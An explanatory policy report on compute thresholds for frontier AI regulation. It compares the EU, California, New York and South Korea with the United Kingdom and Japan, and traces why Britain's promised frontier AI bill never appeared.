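# Why the United Kingdom and Japan avoided statutory compute thresholds for frontier AI

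## What is a compute threshold, and what does it trigger?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or its developer. Lawmakers use it to identify frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, without testing every model on the market. The European Union set one in its AI Act in 2024. California and New York followed in 2025, and South Korea's government included one in the draft decree accompanying its AI Basic Act. The United Kingdom has promised a frontier AI law since 2024 but has not introduced one, and Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 that sets no threshold for models. Both countries rely mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation.

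### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The EU Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A FLOP count is a total, whereas FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed. Even specialists confuse the two. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion Nvidia H100 processors running at full speed.

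For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

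For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, it gives 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, training it on the same 50 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth as much.

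Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware they used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Under the guidelines' assumptions for an H100 (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of it achieved), about 20,000 chips would take just under four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

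Which compute counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even discarded samples. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one. It also allows an error of 30% either way, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than the 10^25 threshold.

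### What the enacted thresholds switch on

A trigger is the test that determines whether a duty applies, and a compute threshold is one kind. A capability threshold covers models that reach a measured or judged level of ability. A revenue test is based on the size of the company. Designation is an official decision that names a particular model or company. Current laws mostly combine these triggers.

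The EU's underlying test is capability. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The guidelines call for providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, since companies book their computing capacity in advance. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must test the model, including by adversarial attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents,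 and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), any developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models that they use only internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than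 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

New York ended up with nearly the same design. Its RAISE Act first combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a $500 million revenue test replaced the cost test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. All frontier developers must produce a transparency report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and companies that only build on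 other firms' models have no obligations under the Act.

The Korean entry is less certain because sources conflict on whether the final decree kept the draft's safety provisions. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a draft decree under which systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP need a risk management plan and measures to protect users. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reported that the science ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the decree signed on 21 January 2026 omits the safety provisions announced in the draft. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, still tells companies with large-scale advanced AI to check their compliance before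 launch. This suggests that the safety duty survived in some form, but it is unclear whether the 10^26 FLOP threshold did.

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Effect of the number | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that the provider can rebut; designation also possible | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission; fines from 2 August 2026 |
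| California: SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Fixed line | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | Civil penalties |
| New York: RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Fixed line | Transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also published safety protocols | New state oversight office; law in effect from 1 January 2027 |
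| South Korea: AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 in the draft decree; final text uncertain | Fixed line, as drafted | Risk management plan, user protection | Science ministry; fines suspended at first |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None | None |
| Japan | None | None | None | None |

The American figure predates both state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the federal duty. The figure remained in use, and Korean officials cited the American standard when they chose their own threshold.

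### Number, duty and power

Arguments about compute thresholds often conflate the number, the duty it triggers and the power to enforce that duty. The number alone imposes no obligation, and what it triggers can be as light as a notification or as heavy as a programme of testing. A legislature can also create the same duties without a number, for instance by letting a minister designate companies.

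The EU's enforcement powers are separate from its 10^25 threshold. The duties on providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out the procedure. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may demand access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what its evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it may order interim measures that keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings. South Korea has moved more slowly on enforcement, with a grace period after its Act entered into force, as Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*.

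The thresholds also differ in whether they set a presumption or a fixed line, as the table's third column shows. An EU provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced systems, using evidence such as benchmark scores or details of the architecture and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. It cannot use good safeguards as an argument, because on the Commission's reading a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage. If the Commission accepts the case, the model leaves the class.

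SB 53's definition has no such exception. It classes a foundation model as a frontier model if it was trained using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or dangerous it is. A fixed line is cheaper to administer and gives companies more certainty, but misclassifications take longer to correct. The Commission must adjust the EU threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation) when technology requires it, and can designate individual models below the threshold in the meantime. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, once a year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

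### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the first full case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They proposed using thresholds as an initial filter to identify which models regulators should examine more closely before deciding what safeguards are appropriate. Heim returned to the subject with Erben, Negele and colleagues in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

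Much of the case for compute thresholds rests on timing. A regulator can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists, when the developer may be days from release. Compute is known roughly in advance, because developers have to budget for chips. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies and most universities. Compute is comparatively hard to dispute, too. Two laboratories can argue for months over which test shows that a model could help a novice build a weapon, but they should agree on a FLOP count to within a modest margin, and a cloud provider's records could help to check it without exposing trade secrets. California's legislature evidently values these properties, since it told the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can know before training if it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it.

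Verification is harder in practice than that claim suggests. Erben and colleagues note that, among the companies then building reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. They also ask for clearer rules on what "cumulative" compute includes. Outsiders can often estimate a model's compute to the right order of magnitude, which is enough unless the model is close to the threshold.

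The more serious objection is that lawmakers use compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities, and it is becoming a less reliable one. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 7.5 × 10^25 in two years, and would fall below the American threshold with the same dangerous skills. Distillation has a similar effect, since under the EU guidelines the small model's count does not include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A model that works through a problem at length before answering may also perform far better than its training compute would suggest, because it uses extra operations after training has ended.

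Erben and colleagues accept that these developments have weakened the link, but still call compute the best proxy available before deployment. They propose a narrower use for it, in which a threshold identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time rather than tracking a fixed level of ability. A government tracking a fixed level of danger would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, while one tracking the leading 10 or 20 models would have to raise it as developers spend more. The Commission leans towards the second approach, since its guidelines treat "high-impact capabilities" as a level that moves with the most advanced models. The EU amended other parts of its AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25.

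Compute remains defensible as a filter for selecting a few models for proper examination, but it was never a very good measure of danger and is getting worse. A law that uses a compute threshold needs some way to exempt harmless models above it and cover dangerous ones below it, which the EU has and the American states largely lack.

Britain and Japan have neither a compute threshold nor the duties that one triggers elsewhere. A company that released the 3 × 10^26 FLOP model described above would have to notify the European Commission and publish a transparency report in California. Its training compute would trigger no duties in Britain, where the government has not introduced a bill, or in Japan, where the AI Promotion Act contains no compute threshold.

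## How did Britain's promised AI bill fail to appear?

The British government initially saw no immediate need for a new AI law. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a policy statement that often precedes legislation) on AI regulation. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. The principles would have no statutory force at first. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the strategy as governing AI at the point of use without regulating the technology directly. For example, a medicines regulator might examine a diagnostic tool built on a large language model, but no regulator was responsible for examining the language model itself. A compute threshold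 applies to the developer, often before the model has any users, so a framework based on use had little need for one.

### From principles to a manifesto promise

Sunak shifted his position slightly in November 2023, when he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the Press Association's account in LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), he acknowledged that binding rules would probably be necessary but insisted that he would not "rush to regulate". For the time being, he offered a voluntary agreement under which governments could test new models before release. Its signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

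Labour, then in opposition, responded the same day with a more specific promise than any it later made in government. It said it would force companies to report before they trained models over "a certain capability threshold", and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. To report before training, companies would have had to forecast their next model's abilities, or the government would have had to use training compute as a stand-in. In the Press Association's account, Labour gave neither a level for the threshold nor a method of measuring it.

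Over the following months the two parties' positions drew closer. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government made a case for future binding requirements on developers. Rumours also persisted that the Conservatives were working on a bill. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024), people widely expected it to make the leading developers' voluntary commitments mandatory. The Conservatives lost office before publishing any such bill, and the rumours are the only evidence for it cited here.

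Labour published its election manifesto on 13 June 2024. Its sentence on AI, printed in full by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The manifesto dropped the previous November's capability threshold and duty to report before training. The earlier promise had singled out models, but the new one singled out companies. A government could implement it by designating companies, but Labour did not name any. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted on the day of publication that nobody had confirmed which companies would be covered.

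In the same manifesto, Labour promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators approve new technologies faster. It launched the office within months of winning the election.

### The King's Speech of July 2024

The King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out, opens each session of Parliament and lists the bills that ministers plan to introduce. Keir Starmer's new government presented its first on 17 July 2024. The passage on AI was weaker than the manifesto. It dropped the word "binding" and said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Joe Jones of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compared the two texts in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026) and called the speech "somewhat more tentative".

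In the printed text of the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), no bill is named after the sentence on AI. The name of a planned bill normally follows in square brackets after the sentence that announces it, and the preceding sentence, on workers' rights, ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]". Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and reported that the government had stopped short of proposing any specific law on AI. In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, Edwards and Bond, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, found nothing in the speech or the government's briefing notes about what the legislation would contain. They looked for a hint in February 2024, when Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary by the time of the speech, had spoken of a statutory code.

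Some journalists had expected a full bill that day. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled the AI bill from the speech at the last minute without disclosing why. The official text's sentence on AI, which has no bill attached, is consistent with that account. It is equally consistent with a government that had been in office for twelve days and had no bill ready to name. No official statement establishes which explanation is correct.

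### What the first bill would have done

Kyle gave the fullest account of the bill from a minister on 6 November 2024, at a *Financial Times* conference on AI. According to the newspaper's report, extracted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, the bill would make the voluntary testing agreements with leading developers legally binding. It would also take AISI, the government's AI testing institute, out of the science and technology department and make it an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run from day to day. Kyle said this would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". He also said the voluntary arrangement was working well, which perhaps made it easier to put off replacing it.

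Later press reports described a short bill with one main duty, which would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing. That is consistent with Kyle's public statements, since the voluntary agreement he proposed to make binding was about access for testers. Developers could refuse access under that agreement or set their own terms, whereas refusing would presumably have been illegal under the bill. The government never published a draft, and the press reports do not establish how long before release a company would have had to provide a model, or whether AISI could have delayed a release after finding something dangerous.

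None of these accounts, official or journalistic, gives the bill a compute threshold or a defined level of capability. Tech Monitor came closest, reporting that the legislation would focus on "frontier" models that generate text, images and videos. Producing such content could not have served as the trigger, because a small image generator trained by a university group also produces images, and nobody proposed sending those to AISI. The government would have needed a further test, but the process stopped before it published one. The public record therefore does not show that Britain considered a statutory compute threshold for this bill and rejected it.

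The deadline was unclear. According to the *Financial Times* extract, Kyle promised to present the bill in the current *parliament*, which can last five years. According to Tech Monitor, he promised it in the current parliamentary *session*, which ended in spring 2026 without a bill. If the deadline is the end of the parliament, the government still has until the next general election, due by August 2029.

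### Delay, then a bigger bill

In January 2025, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked the American duty to report large training runs. The following month, newspapers cited unnamed Labour sources as saying that ministers were delaying the British bill to align with the new administration. The government did not announce this as its policy. The report is plausible given the timing and because almost all the companies the bill would have covered were American, but it relies on anonymous sources, and the real motives may have been more mixed.

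On 7 June 2025 The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) reported that ministers had put off regulation again and now planned a wider law covering copyright as well as safety. Copyright was then the most heated AI question in Parliament, where the Commons and the Lords were passing the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth, largely over whether AI companies should have to disclose the books, music and journalism they used to train their models.

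A bill that only required a few laboratories to submit to tests would have had few direct opponents. A bill that also settled copyright would involve publishers, musicians, film companies and every firm that trains a model on text from the web, and ministers had already failed to find terms that both sides would accept. One argument for the wider bill was that legislative time is scarce and a single AI law might have dealt with several disputes at once. But combining the issues meant that the testing duty, which Kyle had spoken about as if the policy were settled, now had to wait for ministers to settle a policy on copyright.

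Pressure from Parliament grew as the delay lengthened. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful systems in a campaign organised by the advocacy group ControlAI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Jonathan Berry, a former Conservative AI minister, called for international rules that would set "tripwires" for very powerful models and require them to undergo testing and have off switches. The science department replied that existing law already regulated AI. Kyle's successor at the department, Liz Kendall, was focusing that week on teenagers' use of chatbots and possible gaps in the Online Safety Act.

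### Lord Holmes's private bill

Parliament had an AI regulation bill before it for part of this period, but it was a private member's bill, not the government's. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023. The Lords passed it the following May, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support, which his did not have.

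Holmes's bill addressed a different problem from the one in Labour's manifesto. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and find gaps between them, put principles into statute, and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It defined AI by function, as technology that interprets data and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions, and expressly included generative models. It had no compute or capability threshold, so software that sorts job applications would have come under the same definition as the largest language model. Holmes intended this breadth. When he made his case again in June 2026, his first examples of harm were applicants whom an AI system had rejected without their knowledge, and benefit claimants.

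### The King's Speech of May 2026

Starmer's government set out its second legislative programme on 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not mention artificial intelligence. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the briefing document published with it, lists 37 bills, including three drafts, on subjects from steel nationalisation to ticket touts, but none on AI. Starmer wrote of harnessing the power of artificial intelligence in his introduction to the 2024 programme, but did not mention AI in his 2026 introduction.

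AI did appear in the detail of other measures. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a summary from a society for technology lawyers, points to the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test products in a "sandbox", a controlled setting where regulators can relax some rules. The government expected companies to test AI products this way. Unlike the bill promised in 2024, which would have imposed obligations on firms, a sandbox gives permission to firms that apply for it.

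Once the bill was left out of the King's Speech, ministers could no longer say that legislation was on its way. The government could still introduce a bill later, since every speech ends with a formula allowing for "other measures". Three weeks after the speech, on 4 June, Holmes secured a short debate in the Lords on whether Britain needed a cross-sector AI law. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows members of several parties treating the promise as broken. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped binding regulation of the most powerful models in favour of what he considered a weaker approach. Baroness Alexander, also Labour, asked when ministers would open their consultation on AI regulation.

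Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, gave no date for a consultation or a bill. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed her to explain the change of approach, she said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors best, so the government would regulate at the point of use. This was a reasonable answer to Harper, who had described the original promise as a pledge to legislate across all sectors, but Labour's actual promise was much narrower. A minister can believe that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medicine and still require a handful of laboratories to submit their models for testing. Lloyd largely did not answer Watson's question about those laboratories. She said that "most" AI systems belonged with sector regulators, which left the government some room to treat the rest differently.

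The wish to stay aligned with the United States had also become a weaker reason for delay. Two speakers noted that Trump had that week ordered a system for vetting powerful new models before release. Alexander thought the order compelled companies to submit their models, while Lord Taylor thought it was voluntary and urged Britain to go further. On either reading, the American government no longer opposed all checks, so a British testing law would not have put the two countries at odds on that point.

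The other half of Kyle's plan had made no more progress than the testing duty. AISI was still a unit inside the science department, and Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that a future government could repurpose it or close it overnight. He had drafted a private bill to establish AISI in statute, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which such bills get time for debate. Lloyd told the peers she feared she would not do justice to copyright, the subject that had enlarged the government's bill a year earlier.

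### The end of the science department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government within days. A written statement to Parliament on 21 July announced the changes (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). They included abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would have sponsored the AI bill. Sunak had created the department in February 2023, a month before the white paper.

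According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet dated 22 July, responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. An enlarged culture department took on online safety and telecoms, and the business department took on science and innovation. The government's reason was that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and belongs with the departments whose work it affects. A second government announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified that AISI would sit in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce chaired by the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance. The taskforce's stated work is strategy and adoption. Neither document assigns anyone the job of preparing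 an AI bill.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, defended the old department as a rare example of a reorganisation that ministers had thought through. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government and said the changes had divided experts. For frontier AI, AISI's move closer to the prime minister may help if he decides to legislate, but the officials who knew the bill's history have lost the department and the secretary of state who would have taken it through the Commons. In the same week, Burnham scrapped the digital identity scheme that Starmer had included in the King's Speech in May, which showed that a place in the speech does not guarantee that a policy will go ahead.

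The new government had not revived the AI bill by mid-September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. It had declined to support a Labour backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

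## What did British ministers argue?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the fullest official reasoning about a British frontier AI law in February 2024, under Sunak's government, in section 5.2 of its response to the white paper consultation. The department expected that Britain would eventually need binding rules, and it proposed using training compute to help decide which developers they should cover. Labour ministers later gave several reasons for waiting or for relying on other methods. In the main debates and committee hearings between December 2025 and July 2026, none of them argued that compute was the wrong thing to measure.

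### The February 2024 plan for a threshold

The department focused on "highly capable general-purpose AI systems", starting from the definition of frontier AI that Britain had used for the Bletchley summit: general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The definition contains no number, and the standard it sets changes from year to year with the most advanced models. The department singled out these systems because they posed some of the greatest potential risk, yet existing regulation covered them least and their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. It left open whether to add powerful specialised systems later.

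The department proposed identifying the covered systems with "dynamic thresholds" that the government could revise quickly as AI advanced. The first thresholds could use forecasts of a model's capabilities, which officials would base on two proxies, training compute and capability benchmarking. Benchmarking meant assessing a model's abilities in particular risk areas to find where high capability would bring high risk. The department thought the two proxies together could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being, though it might need a range of thresholds.

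The department gave no figure for compute and did not explain how it would combine the proxies. A law covering models that passed either test would include a model with dangerous skills that was trained with little compute, while a law requiring both would miss it. Benchmarks also require a model to test, so forecasts made before training began would have had to rely mostly on compute. The department's open questions included how to design a "compound threshold" and whether compute was a useful proxy for now.

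The government would consider binding measures only if it found existing protections inadequate and had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem. And it would have to be confident that the new duties would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

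The government set no deadline for meeting any of these conditions and gave no way to tell when it had met them. Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson made this complaint in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, in the week of publication. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Whittlestone was also advising the department one day a week. They welcomed the commitment to eventual legislation but wanted to know, for example, how ministers would judge whether companies were keeping their voluntary promises.

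### Labour's reasons for waiting

Under Labour, Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, and Baroness Lloyd in the Lords made most of the public arguments for the government's position. Their arguments and Starmer's earlier ones have quite different implications for a compute threshold.

| Argument | Who made it | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules would go out of date | Narayan, December 2025 and February 2026 | A compute number fixed in an Act |
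| Government must understand the risks first | Starmer, January 2025; Lloyd, January 2026 | Legislating now; supports delay only |
| Existing regulators are better placed | Narayan, December 2025; Lloyd, January and June 2026 | Any binding duty on developers, for most AI |
| AISI already gets access without a law | Narayan, February and July 2026 | A binding testing duty, unless it improves on current access |
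| Britain cannot stop the models | Narayan, July 2026 | A power to block releases |
| Rules could deter investment | Starmer, January 2025 | Burdensome duties in general |
| Britain should stay in step with the United States | Unnamed Labour sources, February 2025 | Moving before Washington; supports delay only |

### Would a threshold go out of date?

In its February 2024 response, the government warned that binding measures introduced too soon could "quickly become out of date". Narayan made the point more generally on 10 December 2025, when he told MPs that the government wanted its approach to AI law to remain adaptable, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). On 25 February 2026 he said that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial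 intelligence* (2026). He was explaining the government's interest in regulatory sandboxes and did not mention thresholds.

The argument is strong against a threshold written into an Act of Parliament, because changing the number would normally take another Act. In the June 2026 debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Harper, who favoured a short AI law, warned peers not to repeat the experience of the Online Safety Act and still be discussing the legislation seven years later.

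British law commonly deals with this problem by putting the duty in an Act and letting ministers set the details in regulations, which they can change without a new bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics, recommended this approach for frontier AI. It said that defining thresholds in primary legislation would be premature, and proposed "dynamic composite thresholds" that would combine imperfect measures, such as compute and training cost, and that officials would update over time. It also recommended delegating the details of model access, testing and reporting, since these could become outdated too. It cited the Automated Vehicles Bill as a model for combining a clear aim with flexible implementation.

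Lord Tarassenko suggested that an independent AISI advise ministers on safety and that ministers act on its advice, if necessary using "Henry VIII powers", which allow them to amend an Act by regulations. He was considering whether Britain should ban AI systems designed by other AI systems, but ministers could use the same arrangement to update a compute threshold.

Updating a threshold more often would keep it closer to the right level. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and that ministers want to keep covering the ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Annual regulations would lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two. Just before each revision, the threshold would be twice as high as it should be, or four times as high if ministers revised it only every two years. Some models with that ability would therefore fall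 below the threshold, though a power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, could cover them.

Updating the threshold would not help if compute stopped predicting ability, so the Act would also have to let ministers change the kind of test. To give useful advice, AISI would need information about training runs, which it could get only through a reporting duty or the companies' goodwill. Broad delegated powers also weaken Parliament's control. Lord Clement-Jones warned in June 2026 that the government's bill on regulatory sandboxes risked becoming a "Henry VIII power grab", and he might well have objected to similar powers over AI developers.

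Still, ministers were willing to use delegated powers for chatbots, which were changing as quickly as the models underneath them. Narayan told the human rights committee that the government had found a potential gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots and had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to close such gaps. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a good reason to keep a compute number out of an Act, but setting the threshold by regulations would largely avoid that risk.

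### Understanding before regulating

Starmer argued for delaying regulation when he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations for expanding the use of AI, on 13 January 2025. "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it", he said in the speech quoted in Holyrood's *Keir Starmer*, so that the eventual rules would be proportionate and grounded in science. Lloyd made a similar argument on 29 January 2026, in the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, so the government needed foresight based on evidence. AISI was to supply much of that evidence. In a written answer of December 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan described its role as building an evidence base on risks such as loss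 of control over advanced systems.

This was an argument for delay, since Starmer was describing the order in which things should happen. Its weakness is that it leaves open when the government will know enough. Whittlestone and colleagues had replied to the same reasoning in 2024 that there would never be a perfect time to act. They pointed out that most of the department's open questions would never have complete answers, so it should decide what would count as a good enough answer. They also warned that waiting would allow existing harms to continue, let other countries set the terms of regulation, and leave British businesses unsure what rules to expect.

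Whittlestone and colleagues gave a better reply in their recommendations, which included duties that would help the government understand the risks. They wanted companies to report training runs above a set threshold, give the government regular updates on their risk assessments, and provide AISI with access to models by law. A government that waits until it understands the risks before requiring reports gives up one of its main ways of understanding them. In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute thought that frontier systems did not yet justify restrictive rules, but it also saw a narrow first bill as a way to build expertise and improve the science of testing.

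Kyle's preference for a larger bill, which the technology research firm TechMarketView (2025) also reported, was another argument about timing. He was not objecting to a testing duty itself, since the larger bill would still have dealt with safety.

Meanwhile, ministers were describing the dangers in stronger terms. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* recalled Kyle's warning at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. On 8 July 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard read Narayan a line from a government report on possible futures for AI, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. According to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan called that scenario unlikely but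 described the risks from advanced AI as the most important set facing the country. If the government knows enough to rank these risks first, it is hard to argue that it knows too little to require companies to report on them, though a minister could still doubt that any particular law would help.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

Ministers most often argued that AI should be regulated where people use it. Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that this was right for "the vast majority of AI", because that is where the risk arises and where regulators can most easily act. Equality law already applies when an AI system helps decide whom to hire, for instance, and competition law applies when algorithms collude to fix prices. In January 2026, Lloyd said existing regulators were "best placed" to understand the risks in their sectors, and the government wrote to 19 of them that month to ask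 for plans to enable safe AI innovation. Lloyd gave much the same answer in June when Harper asked why the government had changed its approach. The government repeated the argument in the Lords on 16 June during an exchange about national security, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

If this argument held for frontier models, Britain would need neither a duty on developers nor a compute threshold to trigger it. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had explained in 2024 why it might not hold. The department wrote that general-purpose systems do not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator". It said that many regulators struggle to enforce rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful systems, and that the businesses using these systems may be unable to identify or reduce the risks.

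The department illustrated this with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased hiring records. If a rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim, the law will often hold the firm liable, even though it did not build the model and can do little to fix it.

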